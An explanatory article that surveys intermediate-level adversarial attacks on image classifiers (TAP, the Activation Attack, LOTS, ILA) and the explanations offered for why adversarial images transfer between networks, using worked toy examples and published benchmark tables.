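# Intermediate-level adversarial attacks and the linearity hypothesis as an explanation of their transfer

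## Adversarial examples and their transfer between models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the pixel values are changed, often too faintly for a person to notice, and the model returns a wrong label, sometimes with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described such images for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that an image made to fool one network often fools others, even those with a different number of layers or a different training set, which is called transfer. This matters in practice because an attacker who cannot look inside a commercial system can still prepare images on their own network and submit them.

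Intermediate-level attacks are one family of methods for making adversarial images transfer better between models. They choose changes to an image by their effect on the values inside a network instead of on its final output. Researchers disagree about why this helps, and one proposal draws on the older idea that neural networks behave almost like linear functions.

Early transfer rates were modest but unlikely to be due to chance. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial examples on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. A second network, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, misclassified 20.3% of them, while random noise of a larger average size caused it no errors. Only 6.6% transferred in the opposite direction, so the transfer rate depended on which network was used to build the examples.

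### Loss, gradient and budget

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

A loss is a single number for how wrong an output is. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which for an image x with true class y is

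J(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓJ(x, y), has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it.

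The perturbation r is the difference between the altered image and the clean one. Attackers keep r within a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. This bound on the L∞ norm of r limits how much each pixel may change but not how many pixels may change (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common budget is 16/255, or about 0.063.

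The source model, which many papers call the surrogate, is the network whose weights the attacker has and uses to make the image. The attacker then tries the image on a victim model, a different network that was not used to make it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. For example, Szegedy and colleagues altered unrelated photographs until a network labelled every one an ostrich. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 image classifiers, reports that targeted attacks are much harder to transfer.

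The success rate of an attack is the share of adversarial images that the model under test, called the victim, misclassifies. Some papers instead report the victim's accuracy on those images, so a lower number means a stronger attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) does this, so a listed accuracy of 33.8% means that the victim misclassified 66.2% of the images.

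### Layers, ReLUs and the cut

A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then, in most cases, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The usual choice is the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, write a network of d layers as

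f(x) = W_dᵀ σ(W_{d−1}ᵀ … σ(W₁ᵀ x)),

where each W is a weight matrix and σ is the ReLU. Without the σ's, the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix and the whole network would be linear.

A toy network shows the parts. Let an "image" have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and let the hidden layer have two units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Let the logits be h₁ for "cat" and 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ for "dog". The image (0.6, 0.4) gives h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0, because the second unit's input is −0.2 and ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. The logits are therefore 0.8 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.60, so the cross-entropy is about 0.51 if the correct label is "cat".

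Cutting the network at the hidden layer splits it into a lower part h, from pixels to hidden values, and an upper part g, from hidden values to logits, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). In the toy network, g is only a weighted sum, but in a real network with dozens of layers, g usually contains many ReLUs, and the attacker can place the cut at any depth. A perturbation r changes the values at the cut by h(x + r) − h(x), the hidden-layer change.

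### Three baseline attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It treats the loss as linear around the clean image and takes the best single step under that assumption:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign. In the toy network the gradient at (0.6, 0.4) is about (−0.40, 0.20), so a budget of 0.15 gives the image (0.45, 0.55). The hidden values become 0.35 and 0.10. The logits are then 0.35 for "cat" and 0.375 for "dog", so the label flips to "dog". The flip depends on the second hidden unit, which was zero at the clean image and contributed nothing to the gradient. FGSM worked partly by luck, because the network is not linear over the whole step.

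The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method, now better known as I-FGSM:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))}.

Here α is the step size, often ε divided by the number of steps T, and Clip moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same attack but usually starts from a random point within the budget. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements I-FGSM as PGD without the random start.

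Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients, which gives MI-FGSM:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁).

The total m starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. The method reduces to I-FGSM when μ is 0, and it adds up all the normalized gradients so far when μ is 1, which Dong and colleagues found to be about the best value for transfer. With α = ε/T, the perturbation cannot exceed the budget, though many implementations clip anyway.

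### Why more steps can transfer worse

One would expect an attack that succeeds more often on the source model to succeed more often on other models too. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the three baselines and many later attacks under the same conditions. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterated methods. They measured untargeted success in 13 settings: the source itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences.

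| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average of 13 | Average of 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 38.3% | 33.1% |

I-FGSM fools the source model almost every time but does worse than FGSM on all twelve victims. The published averages understate this weakness because they include the source. For some victims, the error rate hardly changes between attacks. The adversarially trained network, for example, misclassifies 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% of the images under the three attacks. Many of these are probably errors it would also make on the clean images, since the success rate counts every wrong answer.

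The usual explanation for why extra attack steps can reduce transfer is overfitting. A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the source network as the training data and the victim network as new data. They argue that networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries, but that each also has irregular regions of its own. Many small, greedy steps can lead an image into a region that exists only in the source. Momentum keeps the direction of the steps steadier, which helps the image get past such regions. Consistent with this account, when they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10 on an Inception-v3 source, the success of I-FGSM on other networks gradually fell, while that of MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, stayed high.

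The idea began as a guess in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, where Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported that one-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones and offered overfitting as "one possible explanation" that they had not studied further. The size of the advantage depends on how transfer is measured. Between two copies of Inception-v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images, 56% of the one-step FGSM images that fooled the first copy also fooled the second, compared with 46% for the iterative I-FGSM. When all the images were counted, the second copy's error rate was 52% for FGSM and 51% for I-FGSM.

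I-FGSM does not always transfer worse than FGSM. Guo and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on a VGG-19 network with ε = 0.03, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Against a wide ResNet, one of their victim models, FGSM succeeded 39.5% of the time and I-FGSM 64.3%. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) attributes I-FGSM's poor transfer to too few steps, not too many, and reports that it transferred better than FGSM when given enough steps. Targeted attacks now normally run for many steps. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the average success rate of a targeted attack on six commercial models that take both images and text rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, and further steps did not improve it.

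A rival explanation is that FGSM transfers better because it uses more of the perturbation budget. FGSM moves practically every pixel value by the full ε. Under I-FGSM, steps of opposite sign cancel, and many pixels end up well short of the limit. FGSM's perturbation therefore has a larger L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares of all the changes), even though both perturbations have the same L∞ norm. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) gives this explanation for FGSM's advantage over PGD, and notes that adding momentum to PGD also makes the perturbation considerably larger. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that raising the L2 norm while holding the L∞ norm fixed can improve transfer. Dong and colleagues had also mentioned larger L2 norms as a possible explanation of their own results. However, size cannot fully explain transfer, because FGSM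 already has close to the largest L2 norm that the budget permits, and I-FGSM could never overtake it if only size mattered.

The overfitting account also has some theoretical support. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that many short steps produce stronger interactions between pixels than one long step of the same total length. Stronger interactions mean that the effect of changing one pixel depends more on the changes to others. However, the link from strong interactions to poor transfer comes from earlier experiments, not the proof.

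Huang and colleagues drew on both explanations when they designed their intermediate-level attack. They thought that ordinary adversarial examples overfit the source model, and that larger perturbations are generally more effective at any layer. The budget limits how much a perturbation can change the pixels, but it does not directly limit the resulting change in the hidden layers.

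## What makes an attack intermediate-level

An attack is intermediate-level if the attacker changes the pixels within the usual budget and judges the change by its effect at one or more hidden layers. The result is still an ordinary image, which the attacker can submit to any victim model.

An ordinary attack maximizes the loss J(g(h(x + r)), y) within the budget. An intermediate-level attack keeps the budget and replaces the loss with a score that depends on the hidden values:

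maximize S(h(x + r)) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε.

The score S might be the distance from the clean image's hidden values, the closeness to another image's hidden values, or the distance moved along a guide direction v, as in the attack called ILA.

The chain rule shows what the replacement changes. For an ordinary attack, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓJ = (∂h/∂x)ᵀ ∇ₕJ.

The matrix ∂h/∂x gives how fast each hidden value changes with each pixel, and it depends only on the lower part of the network. The vector ∇ₕJ gives how fast the loss rises with each hidden value, and it depends on the upper part g. An intermediate-level attack keeps the matrix but replaces ∇ₕJ with ∇ₕS, the gradient of a hidden-layer score S, so the attacker never needs to run g. Some attacks instead add the score to the ordinary loss, and these still require running g.

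In the toy network, an attacker can start from the "cat" image (0.6, 0.4) and aim for the hidden values of a second image, (0.4, 0.6), which the network labels "dog". The clean image has hidden values (0.8, 0) and the second image has (0.2, 0.2), so the squared distance between them is 0.40. The gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels is (2.4, −1.2). One step of 0.15 against its signs gives the image (0.45, 0.55), whose hidden values are (0.35, 0.10), and the squared distance falls to about 0.03. The network labels this image "dog", although the attacker never computed a logit. FGSM produced the same image, but only because two pixels allow so few directions. In a real network, the two attacks usually produce different images.

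### Early attacks with other purposes

The first attacks of this kind were not attempts to improve transfer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, asked whether a barely visible change to one photograph could give it nearly the same hidden values as an unrelated photograph. Writing xₜ for the second photograph, the target image, their attack solves

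minimize ‖h(x + r) − h(xₜ)‖₂² subject to ‖r‖∞ < ε.

They used L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimizer that can respect an upper and lower limit on every pixel.

The method almost always worked on the source model. Sabour and colleagues tested it on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, using a budget of 10/255 (about 0.039) and the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. CaffeNet gave 95% of the altered images the target's label and none of them their original label, even though the objective did not use labels.

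Deep layers were easier to match than shallow ones. At that budget, the attack closed about 88% of the distance to the target at CaffeNet's last hidden layer, but only about 34% at its second convolutional layer. It also closed 88% at the last hidden layer of an untrained CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights. Large hidden-layer changes under a small pixel budget may therefore come more from the architecture than from training, and the fact that they are easy to produce is not in itself a reason to expect transfer.

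The altered images also activated different ReLUs from the clean images. Of the units in the last hidden layer that were active for either the clean or the altered image, only 12% were active for both. The share was 39% for adversarial images that Sabour and colleagues made by attacking the classification loss. The comparison is loose because the loss-based method searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while the matching attack can use the largest perturbation allowed.

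The paper mentions transfer only briefly. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images made on one network, but usually did not choose the target's label. Some of those errors were not caused by the attack, since networks of that period also misclassified many clean ImageNet photographs. In *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, an early paper on ILA, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) noted that Sabour and colleagues were studying hidden representations, not trying to improve transfer.

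A year later, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, used nearly the same objective for a practical purpose. Many face-recognition systems have no output class for each person. They discard the network's last layer, store the hidden values of known faces, and accept a new photograph if its hidden values lie close enough to a stored set. An attack on the final loss has nothing to act on in such a system. LOTS, short for layerwise origin-target synthesis, moves the photograph towards a chosen set of hidden values t:

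G = ∇ₓ ½‖t − h(x)‖², x ← Clip{x − G / max|G|}.

At each step, LOTS changes the most affected pixel by one level on the 0 to 255 scale and the others by less, whereas FGSM changes nearly all pixels equally. LOTS also stops when the hidden values are close enough to the target, rather than using a fixed budget. Rozsa and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure after 500 steps.

The LOTS experiments altered photographs of twelve people to make each person pass, in turn, as every other identity in a set of 2,622. Systems that compared hidden values were easier to fool than the complete classifier that produced those values. Against the classifier itself, targeting hidden values gave less visible perturbations, on average, than targeting the softmax output for eleven of the twelve people. These experiments don't test transfer, because the attacker has the network that computes the hidden values.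 LOTS is still used for face recognition, for example in *FAME* (2026), a work on explaining the outputs of image classifiers and face-recognition networks.

Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, wanted a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image. Earlier methods needed many training images to find one. Mopuri and colleagues used none. They fed the perturbation r to the network by itself and minimized

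−log(l̄₁(r) · l̄₂(r) · … · l̄_K(r)) subject to ‖r‖∞ < 10/255,

where l̄ᵢ(r) is the average value at convolutional layer i after the ReLU. A lower loss means stronger activity at the K layers together. The idea is that a pattern which already excites the filters strongly will drown out the features of whatever image it joins. Multiplying the averages worked better than adding them, because a product stays small if any one layer stays quiet.

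Mopuri and colleagues mainly aimed to make patterns without data, but they also measured transfer. They made one pattern on each of five ImageNet networks and added it to 50,000 validation images. Each pattern changed between 44% and 82% of the predicted labels on the network that produced it, and an average of 41% on the other four. The pattern from VGG-16 changed 47.1% of VGG-16's own labels and 46.5% of those of VGG-F, a smaller network. These figures count changed labels rather than errors, and a change can occasionally correct a wrong label.

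### TAP: every layer at once

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018) designed TAP, the attack in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, for transfer from the start. They attributed the weak transfer of FGSM and I-FGSM partly to vanishing gradients. In a deep network, the gradient of the final loss can become extremely small at the pixels, so a few steps do not raise the loss by much. A distance measured at a hidden layer gives a stronger signal. They also expected a large change in the hidden layers to produce a large change in the output.

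TAP maximizes a sum of three terms:

J(x + r, y) + λ Σ_d ‖T(h_d(x + r)) − T(h_d(x))‖₂ + η Σᵢ |Rᵢ(r)|.

The first term is the ordinary loss, so the upper part of the network still contributes to the gradient. The second adds up the changes in the chosen hidden layers d. Before measuring the distance, TAP scales each layer's values to between 0 and 1 and applies T, which replaces every value with the square root of its magnitude and keeps the sign. This stops a few very large values from dominating.

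The third term makes the perturbation smoother. Rᵢ(r) is the average of the perturbation over a 3 × 3 block of pixels around position i. If neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, their changes cancel in the average, so the term rewards blocks whose pixels change in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues argued that convolutional layers tend to smooth away fine-grained noise but preserve coarser patterns. They set λ to 0.05 and η to 1,000, which gave the terms similar weight, and took five steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

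The improvement was large with Inception-v3 as the source model. The table gives the accuracy of four victim models on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 86.8% | 97.6% | 100% | 89.6% |
| FGSM | 57.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% |
| I-FGSM | 66.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% | 76.8% |
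| MI-FGSM | 45.9% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 61.8% |
| TAP | 29.4% | 22.1% | 24.7% | 46.9% |

Huang and colleagues later rebuilt TAP without access to the original code and got similar results. With the same source model and 5,000 ImageNet images, accuracy fell to 21.5% on Inception-v4 and 26.0% on Inception-ResNet-v2.

But the advantage depends heavily on the source model. When Zhou and colleagues generated the images on VGG-16, plain I-FGSM was slightly better than TAP. It reduced accuracy to 24.5% on Inception-v4 and 28.5% on Inception-ResNet-v2, compared with 28.1% and 32.3% for TAP. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, TAP and MI-FGSM were about equal. Zhou and colleagues noted that VGG-16 has relatively few layers and that its gradients are several orders of magnitude larger than those in the more complex networks, so TAP has less to correct. That fits their account of vanishing gradients,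 though VGG-16 differs from the other networks in more than its depth.

The hidden-layer term is only one part of TAP. Zhou and colleagues tested its contribution on Inception-v3 by switching off the hidden-layer and smoothing terms in turn. The hidden-layer term alone greatly lowered the accuracy of ordinarily trained victims but made little difference to adversarially trained ones. Smoothing alone helped against all the adversarially trained networks but was slightly worse than I-FGSM on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The large gains in the table therefore come mostly from the hidden-layer term.

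TAP is harder to compare with I-FGSM because, after the last step, it pushes each pixel to the full budget in the direction the pixel has moved. (The printed formula reverses the direction, apparently by mistake.) TAP's perturbations are therefore about as large in L2 norm as FGSM's and larger than I-FGSM's, which may help them transfer. But Inception-v4's accuracy was 70.2% under FGSM, compared with 22.1% under TAP, so size cannot account for most of the gain.

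### The Activation Attack: one layer and a target image

A cleaner test of the hidden-layer goal came from Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Their Activation Attack returns to the matching objective of Sabour and colleagues, but uses it for targeted transfer. It measures the distance between the altered image and a target image xₜ at a single layer,

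J_AA = ‖h(xₜ) − h(x + r)‖₂,

and reduces it with the momentum method of MI-FGSM, with a decay factor of 1 and with each step reversed so that the distance shrinks. Some descriptions of the attack use the squared distance instead. The choice makes no difference here: squaring multiplies the gradient by a positive number, and the normalization in MI-FGSM removes that number again.

The strongest baseline was a targeted version of MI-FGSM, which uses the same kind of update on the final loss, so any difference between the two attacks should come mainly from the goal. Inkawhich and colleagues picked a target class at random and, from a small library of images of that class, chose the one whose hidden values were farthest from those of the clean image. They used ten steps and a budget of 0.07, and counted only images that both the source and the victim had classified correctly before the attack.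 The victim in the table is a ResNet-50. "Error" is the share of images it misclassified, and "targeted success" is the share it classified as the chosen class.

| Dataset | Source model | Attack | Error | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | Targeted MI-FGSM | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack, layer 21 | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Targeted MI-FGSM | 76.2% | 37.7% |
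| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Activation Attack, layer 6 | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | Targeted MI-FGSM | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack, layer 7 | 80.6% | 2.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the Activation Attack mainly improved targeted success, which rose by about 33 percentage points with DenseNet-121 as the source model and 18 with VGG-19. On ImageNet, it caused far more errors than MI-FGSM, but the victim almost never chose the target class. Sabour and colleagues had similarly seen images leave their own class without reaching the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues suggested that the two ImageNet models arrange their classes differently in their hidden layers, so the direction towards a class in the source model does not lead to the same class in the victim. They also found no layer of the ImageNet DenseNet where the classes were well separated, which makes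 a single target image a poor representative of its class.

The choice of layer matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the best layer in DenseNet-121 was number 21, the last one before the output according to the supplement by Inkawhich and colleagues. In VGG-19 it was a middle layer, and in the ImageNet DenseNet early and middle layers worked best. The table reports the Activation Attack at its best layer, chosen after the results were known, while the baselines had no similar choice to make. A layer that worked well against one victim also tended to work well against another, so an attacker could probably recover most of this advantage by comparing layers against a second model of their own and using the best one against the real victim.

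It remained unclear why some layers work better than others. On CIFAR-10, the better layers had well-separated classes. Adversarial images made at those layers also tended to be closer to the originals in pixel distance, but farther away along the two directions in which the clean images vary most. The smaller pixel distance counts against explaining these layers' success by perturbation size. Inkawhich and colleagues considered none of these patterns conclusive, and the layer with the best-separated classes did not always give the best transfer.

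### Adding a perturbation to the hidden values themselves

All the attacks above change pixels. A different kind of attack adds a perturbation δ directly to the hidden values, so that the upper part of the network receives h(x) + δ. The two are easy to confuse because both involve hidden layers, but the hidden values produced by the second kind need not correspond to any image. In the toy network, adding (0, 0.3) to the hidden values of the clean image gives (0.8, 0.3). The logits become 0.8 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", so the label flips. An image would need pixel values of 1.1 and 1.4 to produce those hidden values, and pixel values cannot exceed 1.

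Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that pixel changes (data-space attacks) can transfer between models, but changes added to hidden values (representation-space attacks) generally cannot. They state in the title that representation-space attacks fail. This seems to count against intermediate-level attacks, but whether it does depends on the details of their argument.

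The proof compares two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first has H hidden values and a single output, f(x) = w · h(x), where w is a list of H weights. The second stores the same information in different coordinates. Its hidden values are Q⁻¹h(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its output weights are Qᵀw. The two matrices cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹h(x)) = w · h(x).

Both networks therefore give the same output for every image, so any pixel perturbation r has the same effect on both and transfers perfectly.

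If the attacker adds the same δ to the hidden values of both networks, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's changes by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). Adding δ to the second network therefore has the same effect on the output as adding Qδ to the first. If Q is a quarter turn in the plane containing δ and w points the same way as δ, the second network's output does not change. If Q is a half turn, the second network's output moves in the opposite direction from the first's.

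To find out how much of the effect usually survives, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Under a limit on its L2 norm, the most damaging δ for the first network points along w. The transfer ratio, meaning the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. A random rotation sends w in a uniformly random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/H, and R is as likely to be negative as positive. Its average absolute value is about

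√(2/(πH)),

which is 0.035 for H = 512, the width of the last hidden layer in a ResNet-18. A hidden-value attack thus keeps about 3.5% of its strength on average, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. Large ratios are very rare. Gupta and colleagues prove that the probability of |R| reaching t is at most 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For H = 512 and t = 0.2, that is less than one in ten thousand.

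They then tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that were trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and differed only in random seed. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make one, three, five or seven of the networks assign all the images to another chosen class. The perturbation was added either to the pixels or to the hidden values at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They then tested it on networks they had not used in the search.

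Pixel perturbations succeeded about as often on the new networks as on the source models, or slightly less often. Hidden-value perturbations worked on the source models but hardly ever on the new ones. Some layer 1 perturbations did transfer, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much so close to the input. Allowing larger perturbations made the attack stronger on the source models but did not improve transfer, and neither did using more source models.

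The limits in this experiment ran from 0.25 to 1.0, while common pixel budgets are about 0.03 to 0.06. Hidden values also have no fixed scale, so the same limit can allow a large change at one layer and a small one at another. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a difference in kind exists than of how large it is. The experiment does extend the result beyond the proof, because the ten networks did not compute exactly the same function.

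None of this counts against intermediate-level attacks, because these change pixels. When the attacker gives the altered image x + r to the second network in the proof, its hidden-layer change is

Q⁻¹(h(x + r) − h(x)).

This is the source model's hidden-layer change, expressed in the victim network's coordinates. The attacker does not need to know Q, because the victim's lower part applies it. By Gupta and colleagues' own argument, such an attack would transfer perfectly between the two networks.

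A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so the objectives of LOTS, the Activation Attack and the attack by Sabour and colleagues have the same value in both networks for every image. An attacker using any of these would be solving the same problem on either network. TAP takes the square root of each hidden value separately, and a rotation mixes those values, so TAP might produce a different perturbation on the second network. Either perturbation would still affect both networks equally.

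Real networks do not compute identical functions, so the proof does not establish how well an intermediate-level attack will transfer in practice. That depends on whether a pixel change that greatly disturbs a hidden layer of the source model also disturbs the victim model in a harmful way. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) reports that changes with a strong effect on the middle layers of one architecture also affect those of another, even when the second network was trained on different data for a different task. Gupta and colleagues did not test intermediate-level attacks; their pixel attacks targeted the final class probability.

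Gupta and colleagues also caution that real networks may differ by much more than the random rotation in their theory, and that a fuller treatment would have to consider different starting weights and different orders of training data. They accept that hidden-value attacks can transfer when two models have closely aligned hidden values, and they leave open whether other conditions would also be enough. They judge alignment with heuristic similarity measures, which they have not shown to be sufficient for predicting transfer between a given pair of models.

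## The Intermediate Level Attack

TAP and the Activation Attack build an adversarial image from scratch. The Intermediate Level Attack, or ILA, begins with an image that another attack has already made and looks for a version that transfers better. Huang and colleagues introduced it in a short paper in 2018 and Huang and colleagues published a revised version in 2019. The 2019 version works as follows:

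1. Run a baseline attack, such as I-FGSM, on the source model for ten steps. Call the resulting image x′.
2. Choose a hidden layer and record how far the baseline moved its values. This hidden-layer change, v = h(x′) − h(x), is the guide.
3. Set x′ aside and return to the clean image x.
4. For another ten steps, change the pixels so that the hidden values move as far as possible along the guide.

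In symbols, the last step is

maximize v · (h(x + r) − h(x)) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε.

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. ILA increases it with signed steps, as I-FGSM does with the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign((∂h/∂x)ᵀ v)}.

ILA replaces ∇ₕJ with v. I-FGSM recomputes ∇ₕJ at every step, whereas ILA keeps v fixed and uses the upper part of the network only for the baseline attack. The matrix ∂h/∂x still varies from step to step because ReLUs in the lower part switch on and off as the image changes.

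### Why follow the guide, and why in a hidden layer

Huang and colleagues give two intuitions for this design. The first concerns direction. A baseline perturbation fools other networks far more often than random noise does, so its direction must be partly right for them. It is probably not the best direction, since the baseline attack only considered the source model. Larger perturbations generally work better, so an attacker should accept some drift away from the baseline's direction in return for a larger change. Too much drift would be harmful, because a change in a random direction has little effect even when it is fairly large. The dot product balances the two:

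v · (h(x + r) − h(x)) = ‖v‖ · ‖h(x + r) − h(x)‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the guide and the new hidden-layer change. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The length of v is fixed, so the score depends on the size of the new change multiplied by its agreement with the guide.

The second intuition explains why ILA makes this trade in a hidden layer. In pixel space, the budget caps the size of the perturbation and larger perturbations are easier to see, so there is little room for the trade. A hidden layer leaves more room because two pixel changes of the same size can have very different effects there.

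In the toy network from earlier, the hidden values are h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so the clean image (0.6, 0.4) gives (0.8, 0). Raising both pixels by 0.15 gives (0.95, 0), a change of length 0.15. Lowering the first pixel by 0.15 and raising the second by 0.15 gives (0.35, 0.10), a change of length 0.46. Both perturbations use the full budget and have the same L2 norm, but the second changes the hidden values about three times as much because its two pixel changes reinforce each other in 2x₁ − x₂, while those of the first partly cancel. A real image has thousands of pixel values, so an attacker has far more ways to make their effects add up.

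### The two losses

Suppose the baseline attack moved two hidden values by (3, 1), and ILA uses this change as the guide. Repeating the same change scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. A different pixel perturbation might move the hidden values by (5, −2), which scores 3 × 5 + 1 × (−2) = 13. The second change scores higher even though it moves the second hidden value in the opposite direction. Its cosine with the guide is about 0.76, but its length is 5.39, compared with 3.16 for the guide, and the extra length outweighs the poorer alignment.

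The change (5, −2) is the sum of (3.9, 1.3), which lies along the guide, and (1.1, −3.3), which is at right angles to it. Only the first part adds to the score. The second part doesn't lower the score, however large it is, so ILA does not limit it when the pixel changes that increase the first part also produce it. Several later attacks are designed to correct this drift away from the guide.

Huang and colleagues minimize the negative of the dot product, which they call the projection loss. Their published code, *Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019), also divides the dot product by the squared length of the guide. This does not change the attack, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient.

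They also propose a flexible loss, which scores size and direction separately:

L = −β · ‖h(x + r) − h(x)‖ / ‖v‖ − cos θ.

The weight β sets how strongly the attack favours a larger change over one that stays closer to the original direction. In the example, the change (3, 1) scores β + 1 and the change (5, −2) scores about 1.70β + 0.76, so the second scores higher whenever β is above about 0.34. In the 2018 experiments, Huang and colleagues set β to 3 with I-FGSM as the baseline and 5 with MI-FGSM, and both values favour size quite strongly.

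The 2018 version had only the flexible loss. It started from the adversarial image x′ instead of the clean one and stepped along the gradient itself instead of its sign. With a ResNet-18 as the source model, each victim's accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between the two versions. With an SENet-18 as the source, the 2019 version lowered victim accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points more than the 2018 version did.

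With careful tuning, the flexible loss can slightly outperform the projection loss. Huang and colleagues compared the best setting of each on a ResNet-18 source, and the flexible loss reduced the accuracy of three victims by another 1.1 or 1.2 points. But the best β differed from model to model, and an attacker who cannot test the victim has no obvious way to find it. Huang and colleagues therefore used the projection loss for most of their results.

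### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Huang and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, SENet-18, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. Each classified about 95% of the clean test images correctly, so nearly all the errors below come from the attacks. They made adversarial versions of all 10,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 0.015, about a quarter of the common 16/255.

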